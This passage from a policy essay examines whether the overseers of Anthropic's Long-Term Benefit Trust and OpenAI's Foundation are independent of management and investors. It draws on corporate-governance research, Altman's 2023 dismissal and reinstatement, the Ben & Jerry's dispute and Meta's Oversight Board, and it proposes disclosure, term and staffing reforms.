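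Ordinary companies provide some evidence on how much this matters. In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack studied large American companies. They found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more with conflicts of interest (such as business ties to the company) when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Share prices also rose less when these companies announced an independent director, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because those committees chose the candidates themselves, while Anthropic's only hears about future trustees, and because Daniela Amodei is the president, not the chief executive, although the chief executive is her brother.

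There is no public evidence that a manager has blocked a candidate for the Trust. But a successful objection would leave no trace, because the trustees would appoint someone else.

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, has a more direct role in choosing his overseers, because he is one of the Foundation's eleven directors and votes on who joins them. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of a company's directors who had joined after its chief executive took office. Boards with a high share were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, and they paid the chief executive more. Nine of the Foundation's ten other directors joined after Altman became chief executive, all of them after the failed attempt to dismiss him. The measure is crude, though, because it treats Paul Christiano, who publicly doubts that OpenAI is on track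 to control the risks of AI, as no more independent than a friend of Altman's would be.

### Pay and the next job

Anthropic cites its trustees' lack of equity as a reason to regard them as independent of management and investors. Having no equity removes the ordinary motive to push up the share price, but trustees could still hope for a better-paid job at the company later.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026. On August 4, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He reports directly to Daniela Amodei, according to a brief Chinese news item by 杨. So about seven months after he began overseeing Anthropic's managers, he went to work for one of them. During those months, the Trust appointed two directors and one new trustee.

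Cuéllar's move from trustee to global affairs chief has an innocent explanation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, reports that the company was on a Pentagon blacklist and in a fight over export controls. Cuéllar had worked in the Obama White House, run a foreign policy institute and helped to shape AI policy in California. This experience made him both a good trustee and an obvious person to hire, and he gave up his seat when he took the job.

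Nothing known about Cuéllar's time as a trustee shows that he went easy on the company. A fair judgment would depend on when the talks about the job began and whether he kept out of the Trust's decisions while they lasted. Every future trustee will also know that Anthropic has hired from the Trust. The company's executives can expect far more money than its trustees, so a trustee who wanted such a job would have a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

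OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when Fidji Simo moved from its board to a senior executive post. She then reported to Altman, whom she had been overseeing. As at Anthropic, this is evidence of an opportunity for capture, and neither company has shown that it would refuse to make such a move again.

Research on regulators who later join the industry gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to clients of law firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be lower quality. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the US securities regulator to defend companies had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because a strong record impressed employers. Some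 lawyers who joined firms in Washington were an exception.

The difference may be that a prosecutor can impress a law firm by winning difficult cases against somebody else's client, whereas a trustee oversees only one company and would be asking for a job from the same people she had been tough on.

### The same people on two boards

Suppose the directors of OpenAI Group vote to spend so much on data centers that the company needs to release a model early to pay its bills. Later, the Foundation's board has to consider whether those directors have put revenue ahead of the mission. Nine of its eleven members also sit on the Group's board, so they would be judging a decision they helped make. Even honest members could find their own earlier reasoning persuasive.

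Directors who sit on both boards also hear the case for a decision mainly from the managers who want it, once on each board. The two directors who serve only the Foundation could ask different questions, but by then their colleagues may have spent weeks on the subject and settled on an answer.

Some of the shared directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service software built partly on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app offers access to the models. Robin Vince's bank, BNY, signed a multi-year agreement to use OpenAI's technology in 2025. These ties don't oblige a director to favor OpenAI, and he can recuse himself from a vote on his own firm's contract. But his business may benefit when OpenAI releases better models, and he can't easily recuse himself from every decision that affects whether it keeps releasing them.

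Critics can show that this arrangement makes capture easy. To show that capture has happened, they would need a case in which the Foundation's directors accepted something that a separate board would have refused. Such a case is hard to identify because the overlap leaves no separate board to disagree in public.

### How Sam Altman came back

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board had complete formal authority over the company. No investor had a vote on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

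In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the request of the outside directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted he hadn't checked all of it with the people involved. He said he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear.

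On Friday, November 17, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman on a video call. In their public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. They removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Murati became interim chief executive.

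Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision or explain it. Employees also had money at stake. They expected to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Without Altman, the deal might not go ahead. The directors negotiated with Altman but couldn't agree on terms. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

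On Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. About 500 employees signed at first, and by that evening more than 700 of roughly 770 had. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

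The directors could still have refused. According to the letter, they had told executives that letting the company collapse would be "consistent with the mission". Sutskever testified that over the same weekend they had also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge. But with the staff gone, the board would have controlled very little, and most of OpenAI's researchers would have been working at Microsoft with no nonprofit overseeing them. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to bring Altman back under a new board. In return, Altman and Brockman would stay off the board at first, and an outside law firm would investigate. Microsoft later received a seat as a non-voting observer, which it gave up in July 2024.

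The law firm, WilmerHale, reported in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The board that received the report had been formed under the agreement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only the summary.

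Sutskever gave a different reason for the failure, testifying that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to cheer, but he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either. Toner's explanation, in her podcast interview, was that staff had heard their only choices were Altman's return or the end of the company, and that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

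These accounts can all be partly true, and they affect what the episode is evidence of. The old directors weren't captured at the end, since they acted against management and suffered greatly for it. They lost because staff and Microsoft had the real authority. The later board is a better candidate for capture, because its members knew what had happened to the people they replaced. But they might have honestly judged that Altman was the right chief executive, as most of his employees did.

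The threat that staff will leave could work against trustees at Anthropic too. Its researchers are at least as easy for competitors to hire as OpenAI's, and if the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders would be well placed to start again elsewhere. Staff could in principle use the same threat to defend the trustees if managers overrode them on a question of safety. But trustees who meet employees only through managers shouldn't rely on this support. OpenAI's old board gave its staff no detailed reasons for dismissing Sam Altman, and had no support among them when they threatened to leave.

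### Investors who need no votes

Investors can put pressure on trustees by attaching conditions to money that a company has already planned to spend. In the spring of 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with the first $10 billion due almost immediately. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete its restructuring by the end of the year. A funding round in October 2024 had a similar condition that could turn investors' money into debt if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years.

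SoftBank had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it could still put pressure on the directors, who would be deciding whether a new structure was good for the mission while knowing that a late or negative answer could cost $20 billion. Managers could also tell the directors, truthfully, that the company had planned on receiving all the money.

The deadline seems to have influenced when OpenAI restructured more than what it agreed to. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general and outside critics, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and SoftBank did not withdraw. OpenAI completed the revised plan in October, two months before the deadline. The investors got the structure they wanted, which let them hold ordinary shares. But public officials with legal power over the charity changed a central term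 even though $20 billion was at stake.

Anthropic's investors are often its suppliers. Zinner reports that seven companies bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The buyers received Class N shares, which have no general vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), these generally become ordinary voting shares only when the holder sells or transfers them to an unconnected party, so an unhappy supplier generally can't convert its shares into voting shares and keep them.

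Suppliers have more influence through contracts. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent on equipment that Anthropic leases. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the contract. With quarterly compounding, the higher rate adds about $43 million in interest in the first year for each $1 billion of notes.

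Suppose the trustees thought a model needed six more months of testing. The delay would reduce revenue, and if revenue fell below Google's target, Google could withhold money while Anthropic still owed its suppliers for computing power ordered in advance. This could put pressure on the trustees without anyone at Google contacting them, because Anthropic's finance chief would only have to show the board the figures. Outsiders can't work out how long a delay would let Google withhold money, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts.

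The stock market listing seems to have weakened this pressure, at least for now. Google paid about $10 billion for its new shares, which cut the conditional funding still outstanding from $20 billion to about $10 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. The total, about $248 billion, is around 25 times what Google could still withhold and over three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, so Anthropic can afford a long delay in the next year or so.

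The size of Anthropic's longer-term commitments is more worrying. They total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for them. Managers made these commitments, which now limit what any future director can do without risking the company. Zinner correctly notes that the suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. SoftBank's deadline is therefore the clearer example of investors influencing a decision about the mission.

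### Ben & Jerry's and the owner's patience

At the American ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, the board responsible for protecting the company's mission disagreed with the owner for years. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, worried about its political and social commitments, so the merger agreement created an independent board to protect those commitments. The board's independent members chose their own successors and could sue Unilever to enforce the agreement. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

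For about two decades the arrangement mostly worked. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states withdrew investments from Unilever in response. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling in the settlements. The independent board sued and accused Unilever of freezing board members' pay to force them to give in. A federal judge in New York refused to block the sale, finding that the board hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December 2022.

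The board went back to court in November 2024. It accused Unilever of breaking the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking in support of Palestinian refugees and a ceasefire in Gaza, and of threatening to dismantle the board. In March 2025, it added that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the social mission, without the consultation the merger agreement required. Unilever denied acting improperly. Greenfield resigned that September after 47 years with the company.

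In December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum had already declared that Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, no longer met the criteria to serve. It cited an audit that had found weak financial controls and conflicts of interest at the brand's charitable foundation. Later in December, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made Mittal and two longtime colleagues ineligible. Mittal rejected the criticism and disputed Magnum's right to reshape an independent board. The board's 2024 lawsuit was still in progress when Magnum imposed the limit.

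The owners have a case, since boards often limit terms and nine years is a common limit. A mission body that damages its parent's business over a foreign conflict may also be stretching its purpose, and the purchase agreement gave Unilever control of commercial decisions. But the timing matters, because Magnum set a limit that removed the chair during a lawsuit against the company, after years of argument had failed to do so.

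The Ben & Jerry's dispute is better evidence of an owner defeating a mission body than of an owner capturing one, since the directors kept resisting. It also shows how an owner can make resistance tiring. The owner pays the directors, appoints the manager they work with, and can try to redefine who qualifies to serve. Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position because they elect most of the parent company's directors, whereas Ben & Jerry's board belonged to a subsidiary and could only sue its owner. But Anthropic pays its trustees and supplies their information, and both companies' missions are broad enough for an owner to claim that the trustees or directors have misread them.

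### The case for staying close to managers

Defenders of both companies can argue that overseers need good relations with managers to do their jobs. The experience of OpenAI's old board supports this. The board learned too little from Altman, relied on material gathered in secret, surprised its largest investor and couldn't explain itself to staff. A board on better terms with senior employees might have known earlier that most of them would side with Altman, and might have tried something less drastic than firing him.

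In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision can also leave trustees worse off, because managers who expect to be overruled more often may put less effort into finding good projects. Suppose the trustees' favorite project is worth 100 to them and the managers' favorite is worth 80. In the earlier example, where trustees learned the facts 10 percent of the time and managers 90 percent, the trustees could expect 74.8. If the trustees double their rate to 20 percent and managers work as hard as before, the trustees can expect 77.6. But if the managers' rate falls to 70 percent, the trustees can expect only 64.8, even before counting the time they spent on extra inquiries.

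Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice, but also gives them more reason to interfere. An executive who expects a hostile board will tell it less, so shareholders can do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management. On this view, Daniela Amodei's conversations with prospective trustees are a reasonable way to begin a working relationship, and OpenAI's overlapping boards may hear more than separate ones would.

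Both models deal mainly with ordinary business decisions, where a missed opportunity is a real loss. That loss may be worth accepting for a body that exists to prevent catastrophes. A friendly board also helps only if it can still act on bad news, which friendliness makes harder. The research on Danish foundations found that companies did better when the foundation's board was more distant from management, which at least suggests that closeness also has drawbacks.

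The defense is stronger for conversation than for the other routes. Trustees can talk to managers every week, visit the safety teams and ask for advice on candidates without taking a job at the company afterwards or sitting on the board they supervise. They can also get a second opinion from employees or outside experts whose careers don't depend on the chief executive. In the example of the 100 releases, that second opinion would let a committee find out that ten were harmful when the managers sincerely believed only one was.

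## What could make trustees more answerable without changing who appoints them?

Trustees could keep choosing their own successors but be required to explain their decisions, leave by a fixed date and hear from people other than managers. Anthropic and OpenAI could make most of these changes without a new law or a dispute over who represents the public. But the same people would stay in charge, so each reform would help only if it changed how they behave.

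### Three years without the trust agreement

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023 and explained its purpose and main powers, but didn't publish the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues described more of the design that October. They mentioned that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees, but didn't say how large the supermajority had to be.

The critic who argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, explain how the trustees' powers could change, and promise to announce any change. If the company wanted to keep the text private, it could at least let an auditor read it and publish an opinion. The critic objected only to the secrecy and didn't insist that the Trust be as strong as possible.

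Outsiders have learned a little from Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware and shared online (Willison, 2026). The certificates show that Anthropic changed its official public benefit after 2021, from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. But they contain only hints of the private agreements behind them. In October 2026, loops found references to a Voting Agreement that the Trust had joined, and couldn't rule out that it bound the trustees to appoint directors in a certain way.

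The secrecy let people believe opposite things about the Trust. The 2024 critic suspected that it couldn't do anything stockholders disliked. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the Trust had enormous influence and could block important decisions. Anthropic's registration statement, published four days later, described something in between.

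The trust agreement was one of the 33 exhibits to that filing. Outsiders can now check who may enforce it and how large a stake they need to do so, and can compare Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust with the text. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the view of Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, that the trustees can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, because they might not be able to remove a majority of the directors. Before October, outsiders could only guess whether the trustees' power was limited in this way.

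The agreement doesn't show how the trustees have used their powers, and their minutes, their votes and any requests for information that the company refused are still private. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits doesn't list the old Voting Agreement by name, although such agreements usually end when a company goes public. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, under a rule that lets companies withhold information they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors.

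Publication does not appear to have harmed Anthropic. The stock market listing seems to have prompted it after two years of requests had failed, probably because companies that want to raise money from the public have to explain who controls them.

OpenAI's main terms became public sooner because it had to negotiate them with state officials, who released the conditions in October 2025. As a charity, the Foundation also files a public tax return every year that lists its directors, their pay, its mission, and whether it has written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowers. Outsiders noticed in one of these returns that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. The Trust isn't a charity and, as loops points out, doesn't have to make any public filings about itself.

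### Two pages for the trustees

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit. Anthropic has promised to do this every year and to publish the result. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. The report then assesses progress towards five goals over twelve pages, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The trustees have two pages at the end for commentary.

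This gives the trustees a regular chance to address the public, but in an awkward setting. The company chose the goals and assessed its own progress towards them. Some goals, such as stronger democracy, depend so heavily on governments and other companies that a bad year wouldn't necessarily be the fault of anyone at Anthropic. The trustees' job, choosing and advising directors, is much narrower.

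To account for that job, the trustees would need to report whether the company had rejected any of their advice, how often it had refused them information, whether they had considered replacing a director, and whether they had disagreed among themselves. They could do this in two pages without revealing any test results. Readers could follow up on these details the next year, which they couldn't do with general praise for the company or general worry about AI.

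The Foundation's safety committee published recommendations in September 2024, after a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. They covered security, openness, work with outside groups, a single safety framework for the company and the committee's own independence. OpenAI also publishes long safety reports on its major models, but these are the company's account of its tests and don't replace an explanation from the committee of why it let a model go ahead. Because the committee can halt any release, each release it allows is a decision, so it has more to explain than the Trust does.

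### Reasons for appointments and decisions

When Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board as a Trust appointee, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei on his qualifications, which included overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. He may be an excellent choice, but she is one of the managers he is supposed to oversee. When Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic quoted her again, along with the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who praised Bernanke's expertise, independence and judgment.

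Announcements like these explain why someone is impressive. It would be more useful to explain what expertise the body lacked, what conflicts of interest the new member had, and whether managers had objected to anyone. The trustees wouldn't have to name the candidates they rejected. If they had published this with each of their last four appointments, they would have had to explain each time why they still had no AI safety specialist.

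Anthropic didn't announce that the Trust had chosen Chris Liddell as a director, so loops had to work it out by elimination. The listing should prevent this in future, because American securities rules require a listed company to report within four business days that a director has joined or left, and to describe any arrangement under which someone chose the new director. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it.

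These rules protect a director who resigns in protest, but they don't cover trustees. Anthropic could promise to treat trustees' departures the same way. This would add almost no burden, and it would give a trustee who lost an argument a way to tell the public about it.

Publishing reasons for decisions is harder, because people may speak less freely when they expect an audience. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which Bernanke chaired for eight years, publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts about five years later. Members learned in 1993 that the transcripts would become public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the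 FOMC* (2018), also found more conformity after the change, but they found better preparation too and judged that it outweighed the conformity.

The pressure to conform would probably be worse among four or five trustees who vote on one another's renewal every year. They could reduce it by publishing the decision, the vote and the main arguments on each side, but not who said what.

### Terms, deadlines and the next job

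A limit on total service is a common reform for boards that choose their own members. It would make little difference at the Trust, where only Shah has served at least three years. At OpenAI, it could remove Adam D'Angelo, who joined the board in 2018. Critics of OpenAI might regret losing him because he is the only remaining director who voted to dismiss Sam Altman.

A single long term would change more. A trustee who can't serve again has no need to please the colleagues who would otherwise vote on her renewal. For similar reasons, judges on Germany's constitutional court serve one term of 12 years, and members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve one term of eight. But a lazy trustee would also stay for years, so there would have to be a way to remove her for neglect. The rule should also be hard to change once trustees are in office. Otherwise a company could change it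 to force a trustee out, as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's, where a new term limit removed the chair during a lawsuit.

Deadlines for filling vacancies would address a problem the Trust has had. With a six-month limit, the trustees would have until February 2027 to fill the seat that Cuéllar left in August. They might choose someone unsuitable to meet the deadline, so a sensible rule would let them miss it if they published their reasons and a new date.

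Managers also shouldn't benefit from an empty seat. If the chief executive can still break ties on Anthropic's board, as he could before the listing, the company could suspend that power on safety questions whenever one of the Trust's board seats is empty. This could produce deadlock, but it would give managers a reason to help the trustees fill the seat quickly.

The attorneys general's deadline worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees could set one for themselves, but nobody could make them keep it.

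Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a waiting period before its trustees can take a job at the company. A one-year ban would have stopped Cuéllar from joining Anthropic's staff and Fidji Simo from moving from OpenAI's board to its management. Auditors have worked under a similar rule since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. An American accounting firm generally can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked for the firm on that company's audit within the previous year.

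A ban would mainly burden the people the Trust most needs. A former central banker doesn't expect to work at an AI company, but a mid-career safety researcher probably does, and she might turn down a trustee's modest pay if serving ruled out her most likely employer. One compromise is to ban trustees from jobs only at the company they oversee. That rule would still have let Paul Christiano join OpenAI's board two years after leaving Anthropic's Trust. Another is to make trustees disclose job talks as soon as they begin and stop voting until the talks end. That would deter less, but it would show whether a trustee had made decisions about her future boss.

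### Staff, money and complaints

Part-time trustees with other jobs can't investigate much themselves. When Richard Fontaine joined the Trust, he mentioned meeting its team, so the trustees seem to have some help. Anthropic has said little about how big the team is, who hires its members or what they can spend. If they work for Anthropic rather than for the trustees, an analyst hoping for promotion may hesitate to tell the trustees that the company's president is wrong.

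Ten well-paid analysts might cost $10 million a year. If Anthropic had to approve the budget every year, it could cut it after a disagreement. It could instead give the Trust an endowment of $250 million, which would pay for the analysts at a spending rate of 4 percent. The endowment would be about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales. The trustees could not invest it in Anthropic stock, because that would give them the financial interest that the founders wanted them not to have. The Foundation can easily afford its own analysts.

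Independent staff would still need information from inside the company. METR, Apollo Research and other outside groups have tested models for both companies. The trustees could ask to receive each evaluator's full report at the same time as managers, and could question the evaluator without managers in the room. Every extra copy of a dangerous test result could leak, but five or eleven more readers would add little risk when hundreds of employees may already have access.

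Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for staff to report safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The description mentions no direct route to the trustees. Under the original 2023 policy, a company officer sent the board and the Trust a quarterly report that had to note any failures. These reports were useful, but the officer decided what counted as a failure.

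California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Nine of the Foundation's directors should therefore see OpenAI's reports, because they also sit on the Group's board. The law doesn't entitle Anthropic's trustees or the two Foundation directors who aren't on the Group's board to see their companies' reports, because they are neither officers nor directors of those companies. Both companies could add them as recipients. Some complaints would be grudges or misunderstandings, and the trustees would need staff to sort them. But that would be better than depending on chance conversations, as OpenAI's old board did with the GPT-4 test in India.

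### A review by someone else

Every few years, the trustees could invite an outsider to read their minutes, interview them and the managers, and publish a judgment on how well the trustees were doing their job. Bernanke carried out a review of this kind for the Bank of England, which asked him in 2023 to examine its economic forecasting after it had badly underestimated inflation. In his report, published in April 2024, he criticized the bank's outdated software and made 12 recommendations. The bank promised to act on all of them.

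WilmerHale's review of OpenAI was less satisfactory, because the public saw only a summary. To avoid this, trustees would have to promise in advance to publish the whole report, apart from security secrets, and choose a reviewer who didn't want more work from the company. Even then, the reviewer could only embarrass the trustees. Neither company has announced regular reviews of its trustees.

### Meta's Oversight Board

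Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has gone furthest in making a company-funded body explain its decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, takes appeals from users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. The board accepts few cases, but it publishes a reasoned ruling on each one. Meta helped choose the first members and the board has largely chosen its own since then, so its selection process resembles the Trust's.

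Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust so that the company can't stop paying salaries after a ruling it dislikes. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The board also publishes its trust agreement. In one amendment (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta states that it intends to follow the board's decisions on individual posts. A later version of the agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) still has a section on actions that need the consent of Meta, the settlor.

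Users submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, according to the board's annual report. The board published 12 case decisions that year, about one for every 100,000 appeals, and overturned Meta's decision in nine. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must reply publicly but can refuse. By April 2023 the board had made 191 recommendations. It counted about two-thirds as fully or partly implemented or in progress, a generous measure because it includes work that Meta had only begun.

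A case from Cambodia shows the limits of the board's power. In June 2023, the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and called on the company to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts.

Meta can also change the rules that the board applies. In January 2025, it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board couldn't reverse the changes, but three months later it complained that Meta had acted hastily and had published nothing about any prior human rights review.

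The Oversight Board was still active and critical of Meta in the autumn of 2026. In September, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician, ruling that the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). In October, its co-chairs issued a statement on Meta's handling of election content and of an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for removing the material, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

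Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's directors, but they have published very little about how they use that power. Meta's Oversight Board has no say over who runs Meta, but it has to give reasons for its rulings. Its record suggests that a body can publish its reasoning for years, and rule against the company that pays for it, without losing its funding. That record is weaker evidence for AI companies, because deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a model could cost Anthropic or OpenAI billions of dollars.

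### Who would act on what the trustees publish?

Ortutay reports that Gadinis expects Anthropic's listing to reveal much more about the company, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as Anthropic's formal safeguards. That seems plausible for anything that affects the share price, but investors have less reason to ask whether the trustees read a safety report properly, especially if the release made money. Public shareholders who dislike the answer can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

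Disclosure can fall short of its expected benefits even when people can act on it immediately. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) linked the grades to cleaner kitchens and a fall of about 20 percent in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the evidence and concluded that an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region explained the apparent fall in illness. Diners could leave a restaurant with a bad grade, but most people can't respond as easily to a dangerous AI model.

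The same information would therefore matter more at OpenAI, where two attorneys general could use it to demand records or go to court. Anthropic's listing does add one penalty, because investors and regulators can sue over false statements in its securities filings. This makes precise statements more useful than vague ones, since a claim that the trustees reviewed a risk report on March 3 is much easier to prove false than a claim that they take safety seriously.

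Some secrecy is justified whoever the audience is. Nobody should publish test results that explain how a model helped someone make a virus more dangerous, or details of a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed. Employees who complain in confidence also need protection. But these are reasons to withhold particular facts, often only for a time, and they don't justify silence about whether the trustees met or how they voted.

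The invented trustees who kept their directors after the virus warning could have published a short statement within a month. In it, they could have disclosed that the safety team had asked for two more months and that the trustees had voted three to two against replacing anyone, and explained why the majority thought the risk acceptable. A government testing institute with access to the full report could then have checked whether the statement was fair. If the institute had publicly disagreed, the trustees would have been under far more pressure to reconsider, but they could still have kept the same directors and renewed one another's terms.

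## Would directors chosen to represent the public do better?

Even if trustees published their reasons and left on time, the previous trustees would still have picked them. Some reformers would rather fill seats with public-interest directors, board members whose job is to speak for the public instead of shareholders. American lawyers and consumer advocates developed the idea in the 1970s, and politicians have revived it for AI companies.

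### Two designs from the 1970s

Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed public directors in *Where the Law Ends* (1975) because he thought punishment did too little to control large companies. A fine mostly costs the shareholders, who didn't make the decision. Prosecutors struggle to identify the person who did, partly because employees avoid passing bad news upwards, so the people at the top can often say truthfully that they didn't know. Stone wanted to change how companies gather information and make decisions. Hirschtick (1976), in *The Conscience of a Corporation*, a review of the book, describes the two kinds of director he had in mind:

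- **General public directors** would sit on the boards of the largest companies, 262 of them on 1973 figures. A new Federal Corporations Commission would appoint them, and the number would depend on the company's sales or assets. They would work half-time with their own staff. Their nine duties would include checking that the company obeyed the law and running a hotline for whistleblowers.
- **Special public directors** would go to companies that kept breaking the law, or to industries with a particular problem, such as the health of asbestos workers. Courts or government agencies would appoint them.

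A special public director would suit an AI company better because she could be an expert on one particular danger. In the hypothetical case of the virus warning, a biologist in this post could have had her staff check the safety team's tests, then asked the managers at the board meeting why they couldn't wait two months. A part-time trustee could have asked the same question but would have found it harder to judge the answer.

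In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), Ralph Nader, Mark Green and Joel Seligman proposed replacing the whole board with nine full-time directors who had no other role at the company and sat on no other large company's board. They reported that over 90 percent of directors at the largest American industrial companies worked for the chief executive or were executives, bankers or lawyers from elsewhere in business. Each new director would share responsibility for the whole business and oversee one subject, such as employees, consumers, the environment or obedience to the law. The board would have its own lawyers and economists, could demand any record, and could dismiss an executive who refused to answer its questions.

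Shareholders would elect these directors, but managers couldn't nominate anyone. A group of shareholders could nominate up to three candidates if it had at least 100 members or a small fraction of the votes. The company would pay for the campaign, and directors could serve at most four two-year terms.

Shareholders could also be allowed to put all their votes behind one candidate, a rule called cumulative voting. With nine seats to fill, a group with just over 10 percent of the votes could be sure of electing one director. Under the same rule at Anthropic, where shareholders fill three seats, the founders' 50.1 percent would secure two if all three were filled at the same election, and the public shareholders could take the third. But the people who bought Anthropic's shares are investors, who may prefer an early release to a safe one.

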